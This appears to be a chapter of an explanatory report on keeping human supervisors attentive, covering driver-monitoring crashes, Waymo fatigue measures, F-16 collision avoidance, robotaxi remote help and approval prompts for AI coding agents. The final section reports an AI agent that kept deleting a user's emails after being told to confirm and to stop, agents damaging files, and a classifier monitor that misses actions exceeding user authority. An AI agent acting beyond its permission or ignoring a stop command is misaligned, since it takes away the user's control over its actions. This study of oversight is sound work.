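Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stationary Hyundai in a work zone in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 miles an hour, and the limit was 45. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both died.

The Ford's monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. A still from the system's camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her thumb around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

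Investigators seated a man in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified his gaze as on the windscreen. It correctly classified looks at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass, so its estimate of gaze direction was fairly good. It missed the phone use because the phone lay along the driver's line of sight to the road, outside the camera's view. A camera that could see the phone might fix this, but a more precise eye tracker wouldn't.

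The NTSB could not examine her phone, and the records show no call or text at the time, so it concluded only that she was probably using it. She had also been drinking. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 percent, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Ford had not designed the camera to detect impairment, and a gaze monitor can also miss a driver who is drunk or daydreaming but facing forward.

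Her speed also left her less room to stop. With no traffic in the way, she could have seen the Hyundai from at least 160 metres, but a car ahead that swerved round it probably blocked her view for part of that distance. Assuming a two-second response and firm braking, a car needs about 164 metres to stop from 71 miles an hour and about 81 metres from 45.

### When the car should warn

Euro NCAP awards points for stricter monitoring than the Mach-E had. The NTSB compares the two and describes the two-second reset, shown in the table below, as part of Euro NCAP's rule. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets each carmaker declare its own limit of between 3 and 4 seconds for a single long look away.

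| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds (up to 4) |
| Distance covered by then at 74.7 mph | 167 metres | 100 metres (up to 134) |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Looking at a phone at the top of the wheel | Can count as watching the road | Detection earns points |

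The rows on repeated looks and resets matter more than the difference between five seconds and three. If a driver kept looking at a screen for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.4, much as the man in San Antonio did, Ford's timer would never reach five seconds. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the driver would get a warning after about 12 seconds. That is a great improvement, but the car would already have travelled more than 400 metres.

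A determined driver could still get round the stricter rule. Four looks away of 2.4 seconds each, separated by 0.2-second looks at the road and followed by a two-second look at the road, would never trigger a warning. That driver would be looking elsewhere 79 percent of the time. Drivers don't time their glances this precisely, but they do learn roughly how long they can look away without a warning.

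It is also unclear whether Euro NCAP's rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver's two long looks away would have triggered warnings a second or two earlier. But if he then watched the road for two seconds after the later warning, the count would have reset, and the four seconds he spent looking at the screen just before the crash would have been too short to trigger another. The detailed glance record doesn't go back far enough to show whether he did.

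Both of the driver's alerts came from the same early stage of Ford's warning sequence, because the sequence restarted each time he looked up. A system that counted alerts over several minutes could have treated the second one as a sign that warnings weren't working, and slowed the car or ended hands-free driving.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement covers manual driving as well as partial automation. Above 50 kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who looks away for about 3.5 seconds, mainly down towards where a phone or screen would be. At lower speeds it may wait 6 seconds. Euro NCAP's voluntary rules go further, but a carmaker that ignores them loses only rating points.

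The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then require it in Level 2 cars. When NHTSA listed driver monitoring among emerging technologies in 2022, the board replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies". NHTSA presented early results of its own research in November 2025 but had still not set a standard.

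In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, again asked NHTSA to require driver-monitoring systems that add up short looks away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeat alerts soon enough to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, prevent BlueCruise from operating with emergency braking switched off, and restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system.

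American buyers can consult ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In its first ratings of partial automation safeguards, in March 2024, it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary whether NHTSA had checked how well Tesla's safeguards work when a driver wears sunglasses or a hat, or when something blocks the camera. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring failed when drivers had their eyes closed, which is the easiest case for it to handle.

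### Warnings that drivers learn to silence

Stricter monitoring catches more inattention but, as with other alarms, also produces more needless warnings. Drivers may get annoyed or stop taking the warnings seriously.

The IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers shows both problems. About half of the warnings came while drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Most warnings went no further than the first reminder, because the driver nudged the wheel within about three seconds. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by nearly two-thirds.

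The drivers had learned how to answer a reminder, but a manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would conclude that they had become much more careful. The San Antonio driver had learned this too. Earlier in his trip, BlueCruise twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. An evaluator should therefore measure how long drivers watch the road in the minute after a warning, as well as how quickly they make it stop.

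Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that Euro NCAP made several of the 2026 changes to its ratings in response to complaints about "annoying warnings or intrusive interventions". Under the current protocol, a car may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged one, as long as it also compensates for distraction in another way.

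A car can also respond to an inattentive driver by changing when its other safety systems act. To earn Euro NCAP points for this, the car must, within a second of the driver looking away, be ready to warn of a collision or brake at least 0.2 seconds sooner than it would for an attentive driver. At 74.7 miles an hour, a car travels only about 7 metres in 0.2 seconds. When the driver is looking at the mirrors or the instrument panel, which is part of driving, Euro NCAP gives points only for this earlier action, not for warnings about looking away from the road.

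Signal detection theory supports lowering a collision alarm's threshold when the driver is looking away, because a missed hazard is more dangerous then. A driver who is already braking for the lorry ahead doesn't need the alarm, but it may be vital to one who is looking at a screen. Attentive drivers get no extra alarms, and the car doesn't have to warn anyone about a harmless glance away. But a lower threshold helps only with hazards the car can detect, and in San Antonio and Philadelphia the Fords failed to detect the stopped cars in time.

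### Waymo's test drivers

An employer has some control over who works, when and for how long, while a carmaker can't control how much its customers sleep. Waymo uses professional test drivers to watch over self-driving cars during development. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes twenty measures for keeping these drivers alert. The measures grew partly out of the Google trial in which a man turned round to look for his laptop.

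In that trial, drivers behaved incautiously in 66 percent of sessions longer than half an hour, compared with 11 percent of those under 15 minutes. Some slept at the wheel for long periods. By the end, every participant had been clearly inattentive at least once.

A longer session gives a driver more time to misbehave, so some of the difference would arise even if attention never declined. The extra time probably doesn't explain all of it. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute stayed constant, a session would have to last about an hour and a half, longer than a typical commute, to reach 66 percent.

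Waymo's measures start before the drive. Drivers learn to recognise fatigue, and new ones work alongside a second person before they qualify to work alone. When they start or resume a shift, drivers rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. If they choose 6 ("some signs of sleepiness"), they should consider a break and then rate themselves again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because that would give drivers a reason to understate their sleepiness.

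During the drive, a camera monitors the driver for closing eyes and for head and eye movements that suggest fatigue or distraction. If it detects these signs, it alerts the driver with, for example, a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat, and sends the video to several people elsewhere who independently rate the driver's drowsiness. These raters also check routine footage and can't tell which videos the camera has flagged, because knowing might lead them to see drowsiness they expected.

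The car can also give the driver something to do. If the driver hasn't interacted with the car for a while, it might ask a question about the current driving conditions, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't answer, the car asks again, and if there is still no answer, support staff may call. The driver may ignore any question when the road needs attention.

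Tasks meant to keep a supervisor alert have to be small. In the experiments by Parasuraman and his co-authors, people missed the automation's failures because they had other work to do. Waymo's questions, by contrast, are brief, concern the road, and come only when little else is happening. According to research that Favaro and colleagues cite, such tasks improve alertness only briefly, so the car has to repeat the questions. It can vary the timing so that experienced drivers don't learn when to expect the next one.

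Another measure is for drivers who lose track of whether the automation is on, as some of the Tesla drivers in England did. A Waymo car gives a second alert if the driver switches to manual control by accident, perhaps by touching the accelerator after a pothole, and then does nothing.

Shift schedules also affect alertness. When shifts have to change, Waymo recommends moving them later from day to day, since moving them earlier disrupts sleep more. Supervisors can offer extra breaks and give tired drivers other work away from the road. A driver who expects to lose a day's pay for admitting fatigue will probably keep quiet about it, so offering other work also helps drivers rate their sleepiness honestly.

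Waymo found that putting a second person in the car, which seems a simpler remedy, is less reliable than it sounds. The idea is especially appealing after the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test driver was alone and watching a phone. But the second person sits to one side and can't see the driver's face properly. Colleagues don't like to report each other, and drivers took breaks when they thought the other person needed one. Some also stopped watching for their own fatigue because they assumed their colleague would notice it. Only watching a driver is also an even duller job than the driver's own.

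Favaro and colleagues also question guidance that test drivers may need less specialised training once a prototype is nearly finished. A better prototype needs help less often, so its supervisor has less to do. Favaro and colleagues don't report how many missed hazards or crashes the programme prevented, and they acknowledge that many of its methods still need testing on people who supervise automation.

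### Pedals and buttons on the railway

Railways have been checking on drivers for much longer than carmakers have. The simplest device is the dead man's pedal, which the driver has to hold down. The train brakes if the driver lets go, so the device fails if the driver collapses without releasing the pedal. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and an inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The train took a bend too fast and overturned, killing him and six passengers.

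A vigilance device is harder to fool because the driver has to keep doing something. On German trains, the driver has to release the pedal briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on, all within about five seconds. A train at 160 kilometres an hour travels more than 1.5 kilometres in those 35 seconds. The device can therefore stop a train whose driver has collapsed, but it is too slow to catch a few seconds of inattention before a signal.

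Releasing a pedal also takes little thought. Railway researchers have long worried that the movement becomes automatic and that a drowsy driver can keep making it, much as Tesla drivers nudge the wheel. Some newer devices restart their timer whenever the driver uses the throttle or brake, which spares a busy driver the extra task. Waymo's questions are an improvement in another way, because the driver has to think about the road to answer them.

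In November 2016 a tram overturned on a sharp bend in Croydon, south London, killing seven passengers. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps in a brief sleep. He had kept enough pressure on the control handle to prevent its safety device from activating. The operator later fitted its trams with a camera system that detects closed eyes or a turned head and vibrates the driver's seat. Railways and carmakers now use much the same technology, although a train can usually stop on its track more safely than a car can in a motorway lane.

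### Better watching and fewer crashes

A measure can make people look more attentive without reducing the number of hazards they miss. In the Volvo experiments, reminders to supervise kept drivers watching the road and, where required, holding the wheel, but did not prevent crashes among those who expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Reminders may prevent crashes like the one in San Antonio, where the driver wasn't looking, but there is little reason to expect them to correct a mistaken belief about what the car can do.

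Mackworth's clock experiments provide direct evidence that rest helps people stay attentive, but nobody has shown that the same rest schedule works for someone supervising a self-driving car.

The best field evidence on drowsiness comes from lorry drivers, who were driving manually. Fitzharris and colleagues reported in 2017 that alerts from a camera in the cab reduced detected fatigue events by 66 percent. When the company also received the alerts and could contact the driver, the reduction was 95 percent. This suggests that a warning is more effective when another person follows it up, as Waymo's supervisors do. But the study counted events that the camera detected, and crashes may not fall in proportion.

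Evidence on crashes in partly automated cars is much weaker. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the changes were adequate, partly because about 20 cars with the new software had since crashed. It's impossible to tell from that number whether the recall helped without knowing how far cars with the new software had driven and how often they would have crashed with the old software.

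Official crash reports can't yet fill the gap. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total for all manufacturers, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB thinks much of the difference arises because Tesla's cars automatically report crashes to the company. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators contacted the company a month later.

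A company that employs its supervisors can test ways to keep them attentive without waiting for crash statistics. It can introduce breaks, questions or cameras on some shifts and not others, then compare how many planted test events (artificial hazards, discussed later) the supervisors catch on the two sets of shifts.

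## Letting the machine act when the human does not

Designers use breaks, cameras and warnings to make a person a better last defence, but they can also change who backs up whom. The person can do the work with the machine ready to step in, or the machine can stop itself before it calls a person for help.

It matters whether a person drives with an automatic system as backup or supervises while the system drives, because people who only supervise tend to look at the road less and act later than people who drive, while a sensor works the same way in either role. If the person and the system each missed one hazard in ten regardless of role, and their errors were independent, they would both miss the same hazard one time in a hundred under either arrangement.

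### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. Uber had designed the car to leave emergencies largely to her, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

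The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It did not calculate that the car was about to hit her until 1.2 seconds before impact.

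Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such an emergency. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over, although the car did not alert her. After that, the car would brake if braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked up about a second before impact, and she began to steer just before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

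Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because a false alarm might make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. Cars also get hit from behind at traffic lights, so these figures don't show how often needless braking was to blame. But Uber made the car less likely to act and relied on the operator to make up for it, a few months after it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

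As well as delaying the braking, Uber limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Even if it had started to brake at once, under that limit it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour. Earlier recognition would have helped more. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

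The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

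Uber solved both technical problems after the crash and left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false emergency braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so that result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Rescue at the last moment

The US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with a system that can take control from the pilot, even though fighter pilots have at least as much reason as Uber's engineers to dislike needless interventions. A pilot who faints in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths to ground collisions.

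Neither warnings nor additional training had solved the problem of aircraft crashing into the ground. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to react. As a result, it often sounds when the pilot has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

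A machine that acts by itself doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until it is almost too late for the pilot to recover. Waiting also makes each intervention much more likely to be necessary. Suppose that the pilot is unconscious in one steep dive in 10,000, and that a tenth of conscious pilots are still diving four seconds before the last possible moment. A system that intervenes at that point makes about 1,000 needless interventions for each rescue. If only one conscious pilot in 10,000 is still diving at the last moment, a system that waits until then makes about one needless intervention for each rescue.

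The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or get in the pilot's way, the system stays inactive. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them with no protection.

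During flight, the software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began a recovery, rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It locates the aircraft by satellite navigation and scans a fan-shaped area ahead on a stored terrain map, bending the fan into any turn. It builds a profile of the ground from the highest point in each strip of the fan. If the predicted path touches that profile, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

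How long it can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. If we treat the pull-up as part of a circle and ignore the time needed to roll level, an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, and pulling n g, loses a height of

v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up and about 550 metres in a 2 g pull-up. The system would therefore have to start a 2 g pull-up four seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be about to pull up themselves.

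*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort, to find out when an automatic rescue would stop being a nuisance. Each pilot then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The time between that limit and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground is called the "nuisance budget", and the system has to act within it. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was its ability to avoid false alarms.

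In flight tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since the system entered service in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to climb, and he regained consciousness in time to pull up harder himself.

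These rescues include pilots whom no alarm could have woken in time. But the system prevents only one kind of miss, and pilots must still avoid mid-air collisions, for example, themselves. Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots may come to fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. Two marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so pilots could use them to judge how much lower they can fly.

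Light aircraft are harder to protect in this way because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) describe 53 test flights with an experimental version in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system made few needless interventions, partly because it could choose among several escape routes instead of always pulling straight up. They recommend that the pilot be able to disconnect it at once, since a mistaken intervention could cause a collision where there was no danger before.

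### When the driver looks away

A backup can also step in earlier, as soon as the person's attention lapses. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, compared this arrangement with supervised automation and ordinary driving. In a desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology, 91 students drove for just under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop to one side. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The researchers programmed the automation to drive into both.

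Some participants supervised a car that drove itself, either with one hand on the wheel or with both hands off it. Others drove by hand with an automated backup. In one version, the car took over whenever the driver looked away from the road for three seconds. In the other, it took over only if the driver looked away that long and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Another group drove with no automation.

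Participants who supervised the automation did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles, or 31 percent. Most of those misses came from people with their hands off the wheel, and 10 of those 13 people did nothing about the tree. The experimenter judged that drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 cases. The supervisors were distracted 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for drivers with a backup and 53 percent for ordinary drivers. So the backup did not seem to make drivers less attentive, at least over three minutes.

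The two rates of non-response are not strictly comparable, because the researchers checked steering and brake records for the supervisors but relied on the experimenter's impression for drivers with a backup. The number of collisions gives a much less favourable picture of the backup:

| | Takes over when the driver looks away | Takes over only if there is also danger |
|---|---|---|
| Time under automatic control | 56% | 17% |
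| Distance covered | 1,937 metres | 2,471 metres |
| Collisions with obstacles | 12 of 52 | 33 of 50 |

Ordinary drivers hit none of the obstacles. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that considering the danger as well as the driver's gaze safely reduced unnecessary automatic control, since drivers spent no more time off the road than when the system considered gaze alone. Drivers also preferred the version that considered both, at least when the dashboard showed them what the system was doing. But they hit far more obstacles with it than with the gaze-only version, perhaps partly because the gaze-only version slowed the car so much.

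Software faults explain 18 of the 45 collisions. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the motorcycle but couldn't regain control from the car. The system counted drivers as attentive only after they had watched the road for four seconds, twice the intended time because of a programming error. The motorcycle came into view only about two seconds ahead. A backup should probably give way at once to a driver who brakes or steers firmly, even if that driver was looking at a laptop a moment earlier.

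The experiment therefore supports keeping people at the wheel more strongly than it supports this backup. The evidence is better for a simpler backup, automatic emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with only a collision warning had 27 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than similar cars without one, while cars that also braked by themselves had 50 percent fewer. Drivers still had to do all the driving, and the car braked only when they had almost no time left to do it themselves.

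### Cars that stop and ask

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it has to make itself safe before anyone can help. When a Waymo car can't interpret something, such as cones that may or may not close a lane, it sends a question and live video to a remote assistant, who answers the question or suggests a path. The car keeps steering, braking and watching for traffic, and it can reject the suggestion. An AI agent that pauses for approval before a risky command works in a similar way (see the next section).

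This removes most of the time pressure that makes takeovers dangerous. If the car can wait safely, an assistant who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene delays the passengers but doesn't cause a crash. The car can also request help when it is only slightly unsure, because a needless request is much less disruptive than a needless emergency stop. The car can still miss hazards, because it won't request help with one it has confidently misjudged.

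Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars got help every four to five miles and that help sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of their driving time. It had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so each assistant would have been busy 30 to 80 percent of the time. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Even if those assistants were always busy, help sessions could take up only about 2 percent of the fleet's time.

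A ratio like that works only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but some of them also sent requests to an assistant for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. If each of 43 cars sends a request every five minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant gets more than four times as much work as they can do. A company therefore has to plan for the hour with the most requests and for where its cars will stop while they wait.

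Remote assistants make mistakes too. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after an assistant gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider entering the junction fell off. Someone watching a short video from far away may get a less accurate picture of a junction than the car's sensors provide. For some questions, the car should act on an assistant's answer only if it agrees with the sensor data.

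### Nowhere safe to stop

These arrangements work best where the machine can reach a safe state by itself. Even for a car, stopping is not always safe. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. The robotaxi's software misclassified this as a side collision and moved the car towards the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. UN Regulation 157's controlled stop for an unresponsive driver could do similar harm if the car's software misinterpreted its surroundings.

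An aircraft in flight can't simply stop. Auto GCAS can pull an F-16 away from the ground, but the rescue is only temporary if the pilot doesn't regain consciousness. Some light aircraft now have a system that can choose an airport and land there by itself. In hospitals, a ventilator that shuts down when it detects a fault may kill the patient, so the safe response is to keep running in a simpler mode and alert staff. The designer has to identify the safe state before choosing any of these arrangements. If there isn't one, the machine has to be able to keep operating until help arrives.

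Automatic actions can also be needless, as they were in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In February 2022, American regulators began investigating about 416,000 newer Teslas after drivers sent 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. An action that a person can't override needs much stronger evidence than one they can cancel, and a short, mild action does less harm when it is mistaken. Auto GCAS waits so long to act that it needs a violent manoeuvre, which is acceptable for a pilot trained for 5 g but would not be for standing passengers on a bus.

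How much practice people get depends on which tasks the machine takes over. A pilot with Auto GCAS and a driver with a backup system still do the ordinary work, so they keep the feel for the controls that Bainbridge's operators lost. A robotaxi assistant may not have driven for months, so they shouldn't be asked to steer a car in an emergency. Airline pilots are in between, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often.

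A good backup takes away the fright of a near miss, which might have taught the person to be more careful. An employer can replace some of that lesson by reviewing every automatic rescue with the person, as if the crash had happened. The number of rescues per hour also measures how often people would have failed without the machine. If that number rises while crashes stay at zero, people are relying on the backup more. That is a risk because AFRL expects even Auto GCAS to prevent only 98 percent of the crashes it was built for.

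## Approving and interrupting AI agents

A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer, may ask its user for permission far more often than a robotaxi asks a remote assistant for help interpreting the road. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. After enough of these requests, people tend to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

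### A question that can wait

The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent chooses a command. The software around the AI model shows the command to the user and waits for a response before running it. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

Telling an agent to ask first gives much weaker protection than software that holds the command back. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

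Users can take their time answering an AI agent's permission prompt, whereas a driver has only seconds to answer a takeover request. The difficulty is that a developer may get hundreds of prompts in a day. The stakes also vary widely, from overwriting a scratch file, which does no lasting harm, to emailing a customer, which can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's AI model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible.

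Time pressure returns when the user lets the agent act without asking for approval and relies on interrupting it, because a command can delete a folder before the user has finished reading the command.

Prompts also give the user poor evidence, because they usually show the command and not its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code, because a file in the project determines what "clean" means. Even a careful user can't tell from the prompt alone which will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't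 make clear what the command would do.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of whether people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

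Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, decides whether each command may run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
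| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 5 percent of the commands the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The vigilance decrement may explain part of this. Testers may also have come to believe that the prompts were harmless, although 50 harmless prompts show only that fewer than about 6 percent are dangerous, by the rule of thumb used earlier for drivers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have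 been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Because each tester had only one command, the study also can't show whether one tester in seven read every prompt or all of them read about one prompt in seven. An employer could deal with the first problem by choosing reviewers carefully, but that wouldn't help if every reviewer skips most prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and developers protecting their own projects might do better. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the test. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation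 that it protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### How many harmless commands did they block?

In its account of the study, Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. That matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

Without knowing how often the testers refused harmless commands, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse. If they refused one harmless command in 1,000, their sensitivity (d') was about 2.0, which means they could recognise danger fairly well but had a very high threshold for refusing. If they refused 30 in 1,000, their sensitivity was about 0.8, little better than guessing.

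Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
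|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check raises the threshold for blocking but also improves sensitivity, from about 2.9 to 3.6. With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

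Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action would do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the full system catches about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and blocks about 40 harmless ones. The first check alone would catch about one more dangerous action but block about 800 more harmless ones. Adding the second check makes sense if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. After a needless block, the agent usually has to retry only once, so the second check is probably worth adding for actions on a scratch file but not for actions on a customer database.

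Independent tests with harder cases gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which users' requests were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode, running with an older model, missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20 percent). The 89 percent in the August study therefore applies to obviously dangerous commands, and is weak evidence of how auto mode handles commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

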